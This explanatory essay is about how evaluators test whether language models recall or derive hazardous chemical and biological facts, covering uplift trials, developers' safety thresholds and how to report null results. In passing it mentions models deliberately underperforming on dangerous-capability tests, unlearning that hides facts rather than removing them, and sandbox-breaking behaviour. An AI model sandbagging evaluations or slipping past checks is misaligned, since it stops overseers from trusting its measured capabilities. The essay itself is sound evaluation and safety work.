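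Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without the hazardous knowledge would need to reason about it at length in writing, which would make an attempt easier for safety software to detect. This protection disappears if users run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its reasoning. It also does little against derivations short enough for a model to do without writing anything.

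The cost of deriving the answer gives only temporary protection, however, because computation gets cheaper and a derivation has to succeed only once. If the person who obtains the answer publishes it, everyone else can read it, and it may end up in the next model's training data unless a filter catches it. Removing the original text from a model's training data also protects very little if that text is already easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that when a model can look information up with a search tool, a person could usually have found it without the model.

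### What to run beyond a recall test

The most informative comparison is with a model that differs only in its training text, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. A developer may have such a twin at a smaller size, even if it can't afford one at full scale. Suppose the evaluator gives both models the same open-ended questions about a harmless proxy and gets these invented results:

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
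|---|---|---|
| Premises, asked one at a time | 95% | 93% |
| Target, immediate answer | 80% | 5% |
| Target, long written reasoning | 90% | 60% |

A developer who reported only the immediate answers could claim that filtering had cut the success rate by 75 points. With written reasoning, the cut is 30 points, probably because the filter left nearly all the premises in place, as the first row shows. If the last figure had been 8% instead of 60%, the evaluator would have much stronger evidence that the removal had kept the model from reaching the target at that budget.

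When the filtered model fails a derivation, the evaluator should check whether it lacks a premise. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text, so the model may have lost an ordinary fact that any student of the subject would know. If the likely misuser would know that fact too, the evaluator can add it to the prompt and rerun the derivation.

When a model answers correctly at once, without written reasoning, the evaluator should suspect that the removal missed a document or that the model inferred the fact during training. Experts can search the remaining text for paraphrases of the fact. If they find none, the evaluator can ask about the fact's consequences, as Treutlein and colleagues did when they asked what people ate in City 50337. A model that also answers those questions correctly has probably absorbed the fact rather than guessed it. These tests work best on a version of the model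 without refusal training.

An unlearned model needs one more test, because unlearning may have hidden the facts without removing them. Deeb and Roger's retraining method can check for this, but the evaluator also has to retrain a model that never learned the facts, for comparison. In their check on the invented birthdays, such a model scored at most 31.2%, which showed that the retraining itself had taught it little. A developer who plans to publish the weights has the strongest reason to run this test, because outsiders will be able to retrain the model too.

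The developer could also prepare a better proxy before training begins. It could choose a harmless subject with about as many surrounding facts as the hazardous one, remove it with the same kind of filter, and let outside researchers openly try to get the model to rediscover it. Argon might be suitable, although an evaluator would want several subjects, including some that depend on measurements and some that fill an obvious gap. The extra filtering would take little work, and the results would provide direct evidence about derivation in a full-sized model, which none of the three filtering experiments could test.

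## Whether the derived answer is good enough to use

A model can derive a target fact on its own and still give the person who asked nothing they can use. Suppose a baker who has moved to a mountain town asks a model how to adapt a bread recipe. The model has never read about this recipe at this altitude, so it infers that the baker should shorten the rise, because the lower air pressure lets the gas in the dough expand more and the dough rises faster.

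The answer might be false, if the model got the direction of the effect wrong. It might be true although neither the model nor the baker has good grounds for trusting it, which philosophers call a lack of warrant. It might be incomplete, because flour dries out in mountain air, so the dough also needs more water. Or the baker might be unable to act on it. For example, a beginner can't follow the usual recipe instruction to stop kneading when the dough feels right, because they don't know what that feels like.

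In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) scored several of these separately. Amazon researchers and outside specialists had non-experts write plans for imaginary attacks, some with a model and some without. Expert reviewers who didn't know which plans were written with a model rated each part for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. None of these ratings covers warrant, because a reviewer who sees that a step is correct can't tell whether its writer had any reason to believe it.

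Under the working definition, a model only has to answer correctly at a stated rate to count as possessing a fact. An evaluator can check whether the model knows a complete procedure by splitting the procedure into several target facts. But whether someone has good reason to trust the answer, and the skill to use it, depends on the user as well as the model.

### Checking the answer

A person can check two proposed factors of a 617-digit number by multiplying them, and a programmer can test a proposed piece of code by running it. Answers in biology and chemistry are seldom this easy to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. The model could propose a mixture quickly, but only laboratory tests could show whether it was any better. Robots tested more than 36,000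 mixtures over six months, and the cost of the protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram.

A beginner also learns less from an experiment than an expert does. Suppose a model offers ten equally plausible instructions, of which one is right and the others never work. A skilled technician can make the right one work 90% of the time, and a beginner 20% of the time. Each tries one instruction and fails. For the technician, the chance that it was the right one drops from 10% to about 1%, which is low enough to cross it off. For the beginner, the chance drops only to about 8%, because the beginner would probably have failed even with the right one.

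An expert may also recognise eight of the ten as wrong before trying any of them, so the same list is very useful to an expert and of little use to a beginner. People trained in a neighbouring field fall in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and many of them would already know how to run a test.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how well beginners judge such answers. They gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours for difficult on-screen tasks, with or without access to several models. Access to models improved participants' judgement somewhat, but they were still badly overconfident. When they said they were completely confident, they averaged about 45% accuracy with models and about 35% without.

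The participants also failed to use much of what the models could offer. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Some novices may have picked weaker models, but others presumably received a correct answer and rejected it, or never asked the question that would have produced one.

### Who does the inferring

Credit for a derived answer depends on what the person contributed. The Tesla question can serve for all three cases:

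| What the model does | What the person contributes | What the evaluator should record |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "radon" when asked the question | A question that someone who didn't know the answer could ask | The model possesses the target fact under this budget |
| Gives Tesla's age and names element 86 when asked separately, but doesn't connect them | The choice of premises, and the connection | The model possesses the premises, and this person and the model together can reach the target |
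| Answers "radon" only after someone leads it there | An understanding of how the facts connect, or the answer itself | The model can follow or confirm the derivation with this help |

In the second case, much depends on how hard the connection is to see. Almost anyone who has been told "86" and "element 86 is radon" can answer "radon", so an evaluator who reported only that the model lacked the target would mislead readers. But sometimes making the connection is the whole discovery. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers reported fish oil made blood flow more easily, while others reported poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He found no paper that connected the two, and suggested that fish oil might help. A model that could summarise either set of papers on request would have deserved no credit for his idea.

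In the third case, the evaluator has to ask whether a person who didn't know the answer could have given the same help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides good examples in 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. Each task gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing or ranking options, and none correctly decided which experiment should come first.

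The researchers then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence Astra already had. With these hints, Astra got all five right. On one task, its score rose from 20% to 75% after a hint to rank first "the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander".

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was already in the model. The evidence is thin, because they ran each hinted task only once and their company sells tasks of this kind. They also wrote the hints knowing the answers. Still, the hint about causes and bystanders is advice a good biologist might give before seeing any data. If the likely misuser is a biologist, the evaluator can put that hint in every prompt and credit the model with the result. A beginner wouldn't know to include the hint, so the result without it is the relevant one for beginners.

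Credit is even harder to divide in a long project. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the protein project's goal and set its limits, GPT-5 designed the individual experiments, and the automated laboratory carried them out. Performance improved most when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, and a paper describing the record to beat. The team switched to better biological ingredients at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning.

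Gupta and colleagues designed their study to separate help with forming a plan from help with revising one. One group planned with the model from the start. Another planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. If a model helps only with revision, the person had to have the main idea first, and an evaluator shouldn't credit the model with it.

### Tacit knowledge

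Davies used "tacit knowledge" to mean a structure inside a mind or model. Biosecurity specialists use it to mean skill that is hard to put into words, such as a baker's feel for dough or a technician's ability to see that cells look unhealthy. A derivation can be correct and complete on paper and still fail when someone without this skill tries to use it.

The Virology Capabilities Test attempts to measure some practical laboratory knowledge in writing. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It leaves out overtly hazardous material. The person or model has to identify exactly which statements are true in a list of four to ten. Guessing rarely works, because there are 16 possible combinations with four statements and 1,024 with ten.

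Models now score far above the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025, and SecureBio later recorded a score of 52.0% for a then-unreleased model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says GPT-5.6 Sol beat every previously tested model on three of four biology knowledge tests.

Some published scores cover only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, counts 279 questions in the full set and excludes 172 that need images. Excluding them leaves out most of the visual knowledge, which may be the hardest to put into words. The report also cautions that the test measures knowledge and doesn't show that a model could help someone through a whole project.

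Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, criticise such tests because experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't use, and because the tests can't measure manual skill. Even with better questions, the tests could cover only knowledge that someone has put into words. A high score therefore shows that a model has picked up advice that textbooks often omit, but not that a reader could carry it out.

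Newer tests use less curated data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on routine laboratory data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary results. These tasks are closer to what a technician sees at the bench, but the model still only has to interpret the data.

### The laboratory trial

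Hong and colleagues tested whether models help beginners do the physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It chose 77 of them at random to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

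Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together, these three resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and told participants what each task should achieve but not how to do it. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

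| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell growing was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

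After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6, although a benefit was more likely than not.

The trial was too small to settle the main question. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than that of the group without models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting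 a doubling of the odds of success.

Most specialists had also expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 77 people conducted before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, while the virologists surveyed predicted 40%.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners couldn't recognise bad advice or didn't know what to ask next. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image. The trial tested models and beginners together, so a poor result could be due to either.

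### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial provides limited evidence about derived knowledge because most of the procedures are in textbooks and on websites. However, one part of the DNA task required inference. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and of the two products they had to make. From this information, they had to work out which pieces to join and by what method.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined this step. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them made both products, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But many had requested wrong pieces as well. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, which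 left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed and wrong answers were a larger one. The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because people careful enough to choose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. Models may now also be able to guide some manual work, if the user has the equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use the 2025 result to argue that a current model's correct derivations are harmless when a beginner uses them.

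No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat, and the median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures deserve little weight because the same forecasters greatly overestimated the results of the first trial. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but the author considers skilled staff harder to find than money. The author also calls for early work on trials with experts, which are harder to design because success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

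### What the person could do without the model

Every uplift result depends on what the comparison group has, because good instructions add little if people can do nearly as well without them. The trial's control group could search the internet but couldn't use AI. Gupta and colleagues likewise compared their model with search engines and other public tools. In their study, experts sometimes rated models' instructions as highly as a specialist's own teaching, but only the radiological plans showed a confirmed improvement over public tools.

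On-screen tasks have shown larger gains. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for novices with models, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol. CSIS stresses that participants had to write the protocol but not carry it out.

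A developer could instead compare a new model with those already on the market. This shows what the release adds to what people already have, but it can hide a large total change. If each of five successive models made success 1.2 times as likely as the one before, every developer could report a small increase, even though the chance of success would have risen to about 2.5 times its original level. Reporting both comparisons avoids this problem.

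Evaluators disagree most about facts that are already public. Some argue that a model adds no danger by repeating what anyone can read, and that counting such facts would restrict useful models for no benefit. CSIS similarly asks what risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Others reply that finding and assembling public information is much of the work. Gupta and colleagues worry that models may reduce the time, skill and judgement needed to turn scattered information into a plan.

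Zhang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices who could search the whole internet scored 5.1%, while those who also had models scored 27.7%. Public information was of little use to people who couldn't find or understand it. But on another virology task, the organisers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the group with models no longer had an advantage. It scored 53.4%, while the group without models scored 58.2%. Refusals by some models and problems with the instructions complicate that comparison, but it suggests that models had helped mainly by finding the right source.

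Public availability shouldn't change whether a model possesses a fact, because the definition concerns only what the model can produce. It should reduce the estimate of uplift, but only to the extent that the people in question could have used the public source. For derived facts, the evaluator also has to check whether the fact itself is public or only its premises. Libraries held both sets of papers behind Swanson's idea, but not the idea itself. A developer therefore can't show that a reader could reach the target without the model just by pointing out that every premise is in a textbook.

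An evaluator can test this by adding a third group that gets the premises but not the model. In an invented example, 10% of novices reach a harmless target with only a search engine, 20% when given the premises, and 60% with the model. Finding the premises then accounts for only 10 points of the model's 50-point advantage, and most of the rest probably comes from connecting them. For trained chemists, the figures might be 50%, 85% and 90%, in which case the model would mostly save them the work of finding the premises.

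## Reaching and reporting the verdict

For a single fact, the evaluator decides whether the model possesses it at a stated budget and reliability. For a release decision, developers compare the results as a whole with a threshold, a level of capability at which they have promised stronger precautions. Whether derived facts count for this decision depends on how the developer worded the threshold.

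### What the thresholds count

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can help novices create known threats, and OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. One way a model can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In the September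 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind asks how much additional harm people with low or medium resources could do with the model.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Could stored facts be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to produce known weapons | Yes |
| OpenAI High | Help novices to create known threats | Yes |
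| Google DeepMind's first level | Help people with low or medium resources to do severe additional harm | Yes |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Do the work of world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | No |
| OpenAI Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (one of two routes) | No |

The thresholds marked "yes" concern the help a model gives, so a useful answer counts whether the model remembered it or worked it out. An evaluator can learn a lot from knowledge questions about known weapons, and a high score on them may support a verdict that the model has crossed the threshold, but a low score on immediate answers can't support a verdict that it hasn't.

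CB-2 concerns designs that nobody has produced yet, so no training text contains them. An evaluator who counted only stored facts would therefore clear every model, however capable. A developer can filter the premises that lead to such a design out of the training data, but not the design itself. The evaluator also has no answer key to check the model's output against.

Novelty comes in degrees, though. A baker who adds rosemary to a standard loaf has changed only a small part of the recipe. If small variations count as novel, a model could cross the threshold mostly by recall.

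Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, the old text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new text requires that a model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic describes this as a clarification, not a substantive change. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) writes that the update "revises our threshold" to follow the threat more closely.

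The new wording could change a verdict. Suppose a project needs ten derived facts and a model can derive nine of them. The model would help a team a great deal, but the team would still need its specialist for the tenth. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. The same evidence might have led to the opposite verdict if the threshold had been about assisting expert teams.

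OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity also concerns information that nobody has written down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI says a model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". That description sets part of the budget by allowing tools and excluding step-by-step human help, but it doesn't specify the number of attempts or the amount of computation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so OpenAI's definitions may soon change.

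### How system cards argue

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In the executive summary, Anthropic argues for the CB-2 verdict by comparison with an earlier model:

1. Claude Mythos 5.1 had weaknesses that disqualified it from CB-2.
2. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
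4. Therefore Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities.

This is reasonable if any one of the remaining weaknesses is enough to disqualify a model. But any mistake in the Mythos 5.1 verdict carries over into the argument, and a long series of modest differences can add up to a large one. A developer therefore has to check against the threshold itself from time to time. The summary doesn't separate recall from derivation in the chemical and biological results, or give the budget used for the comparison.

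In a published outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 verdict depended on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was a task in the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. The reliance on human work is partly due to the threshold, because software needs a way to mark answers and people usually have to judge whether a novel plan would work.

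Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Its tests included research tasks with a 16-hour limit, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths task said that they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

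However, no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, which tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

These passages are more informative because they include a time limit and some indication of who used the model. The complaint about small variations is also relevant to recall, since it suggests that some of the apparently new work was old. But the quoted results don't show how much the model derived. The participants' statements are also opinions without a comparison group, and the 95% interval for 13 out of 16 people is wide, from 57% to 93%.

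thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. The estimated time saved nearly doubled in seven weeks, and apparently the low feasibility scores and poor judgement still kept the model below the line. Without a stated figure, a reader can't tell how close it came.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A verdict about which facts the model possesses therefore applies to both, although an ordinary user will get much less out of Fable.

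In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting round the safeguards, while results with them help to show whether the developer can safely offer the model through a service it controls.

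### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 harmless proxy targets, each with two premises and a single chain between them. The evaluator first confirms that the model can state every premise when asked separately, then runs four tests with these invented results:

| Test | Result out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 20 right | 13–29% |
| Written reasoning, one try | 55 right | 45–64% |
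| Written reasoning, ten tries, and a checker that picks one answer | 68 right | 58–76% |
| Written reasoning, one premise altered | 10 still give the original answer | 6–17% |

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. It treats the 100 targets as a random sample of similar targets. If 30 of them depended on the same premise, those 30 would tend to succeed or fail together, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

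The 10 answers that stayed the same when a premise changed were probably not derived. If those 10 targets are among the 55, about 45 correct answers may have been derived. Subtraction is enough because the model gives the new answer whenever it works from the altered premise. But 45 is a generous estimate, since some of those answers may have been recalled. The evaluator should also report how many of the other 90 responses gave the new answer, because an answer that is neither the original nor the new one may only mean that the change confused the model.

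The result for ten tries is lower than it may look. If the model had a 55% chance on every target, ten independent tries would include at least one right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Yet it reached only 68 targets. Either the model keeps failing on the same targets, or the checker often picks a wrong answer. The evaluator can distinguish these by counting the targets for which any of the ten tries gave the right answer. If there were 80, the checker picked a wrong answer for 12 of them.

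Nor does 55 out of 100 mean that the model possesses 55 facts. It might get the same 55 right every time, or it might have a 55% chance on each of the 100. To say which individual facts it possesses, the evaluator has to repeat each target many times. The results so far support a verdict about the whole class of targets, with reliability meaning the chance that the model produces one picked at random. If the evaluator had set the required reliability at 0.4 before testing, the verdict would read:

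> The model produces harmless two-premise targets with a reliability of at least 0.4 (55 of 100 correct, 95% interval 45 to 64%) when it has one try, up to 16,000 tokens of written reasoning, and no tools or hints.

With a required reliability of 0.9, the same results would support the opposite verdict. With 0.5, they would support neither verdict because the interval includes 0.5, so the evaluator would need more targets. If the model got 55% of 400 targets right, the interval would narrow to about 50.1–59.8%, which is just enough to decide because its lower end is slightly above 50%.

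The verdict covers harmless proxies. To extend it to hazardous facts, the evaluator needs separate evidence that models perform about as well on those facts as on the proxies.

### What a null result proves

Suppose instead that a model fails all 60 attempts at one target fact. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 60 times in a row about 4.6% of the time, since 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046. The 60 failures are good evidence against a success rate much above 5%, but they don't rule out lower rates. When every attempt fails, the highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

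A rate of 5% is no comfort if users can keep trying and can recognise a right answer.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest success rate still open | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 92% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To show that a user has less than a 5% chance of success, the evaluator needs nearly 60 times as many failed runs as the user has attempts. Runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests cost $10 on average, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost $30,000. A large developer can afford that, but nobody could run a laboratory trial with 3,000 attempts.

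These figures apply to repeated attempts at one fact. If the evaluator tries 60 different facts once each, the 5% limit applies to the model's average success rate across them, and the model may do much better on some. A single attempt has an even chance of missing a fact that the model produces half the time.

More attempts also can't correct a flaw that all of them share. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (taking the best of several answers), though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In the worked report, leaving out written reasoning would have cut the count from 55 to 20, and collecting more immediate answers would not have shown why. A model may also underperform on purpose. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this by having a model grade 1,000 transcripts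 from its dangerous-capability tests.

A report of a null result should therefore state the result's limits. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, in which it said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift". Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off. A statement such as "No successes in 60 attempts under this budget, so a success rate of up to 5% can't be ruled out" is less reassuring but more useful to readers.

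### Weighing the two errors

An evaluator can miss a capability that the model has or raise a false alarm about one that it lacks. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the capability. Let *M* be the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worth taking on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

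If the errors are equally bad, the developer should act when *p* is above 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the developer should act when *p* is above 5%. Nobody can say exactly how bad each error would be, but a developer who thinks a miss would be far worse is inconsistent if it demands proof of danger before acting.

A miss is more serious if the developer has published the weights, and less serious if the people who might misuse the model can already get the fact another way.

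False alarms mainly affect legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks, which another model, Opus 5, answers instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust. Organisations doing beneficial research can also apply for access to Mythos. Measures like these reduce the harm from a false alarm, so precautions become worthwhile at a lower value of *p*.

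When the evidence only fails to rule out that a model knows a fact, it is better to report the finding as uncertain than to report that the model knows the fact, even if the evaluator fears a miss. The developer can then take precautions because of the uncertainty.

Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with a threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that ruling out that a model had done so was getting harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on this judgement alone.

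### Safety margins

Because elicitation may improve after release, a developer has to act before a test result reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% of targets with written reasoning, and better methods found after release have typically added 10 points to earlier models' scores. The developer should then act at 60%. The model in the worked report scored 55%, but its interval extends to 64%, so a cautious developer would add safeguards or test more targets.

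Developers have little basis for choosing that 10-point allowance. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for the growth of models between tests. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It couldn't predict buffers with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

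A larger test budget provides a margin that the evaluator can measure. If a likely misuser could pay for 50 long attempts, the evaluator can allow 500. This covers cheaper computing in the future, but not a new prompting method or a newly published premise. A model with published weights needs a wider margin because the developer can't respond if either appears.

A threshold's wording can also include a margin. Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies when the company would "observe or expect" AI to double its rate of progress. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed it. thezvi objects that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling.

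The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to the documents for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A biology threshold with the same wording would take account of facts that a developer expects its next model to derive, even if the current one can't.

### What to demand of a report

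A short report can still state its limits clearly. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research and published a summary with the two claims it had tried to assess. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR states that it didn't try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

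Reports on hazardous facts can't publish everything. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least publish whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to government bodies that can check them. Most of what a reader needs isn't hazardous, however, as these examples from the worked report show:

| What to demand | Enough to judge the verdict | Too vague |
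|---|---|---|
| Target or proxy | 100 harmless proxies with two premises each | Questions about dangerous knowledge |
| Premises | The model stated every premise in a separate conversation | The model knows the field well |
| Budget | Up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, no tools or hints | The model's highest setting |
| Attempts | One try per target, with every result counted | The best of several runs |
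| Controls | With a premise altered, 10 answers stayed the same | The model explained its reasoning |
| How someone checked the answers | A checker without the answer key picked one of ten | The right answer was among the samples |
| What would change the verdict | 60 or more right answers under the same budget | Significant new evidence |

A report that lacks one of these may still support a narrower claim. For example, if the evaluator didn't confirm the premises, a success still shows that the model can supply the fact, but a failure doesn't show that it couldn't combine what it knew. However, a developer who never says what would change the verdict can explain away almost any later result.
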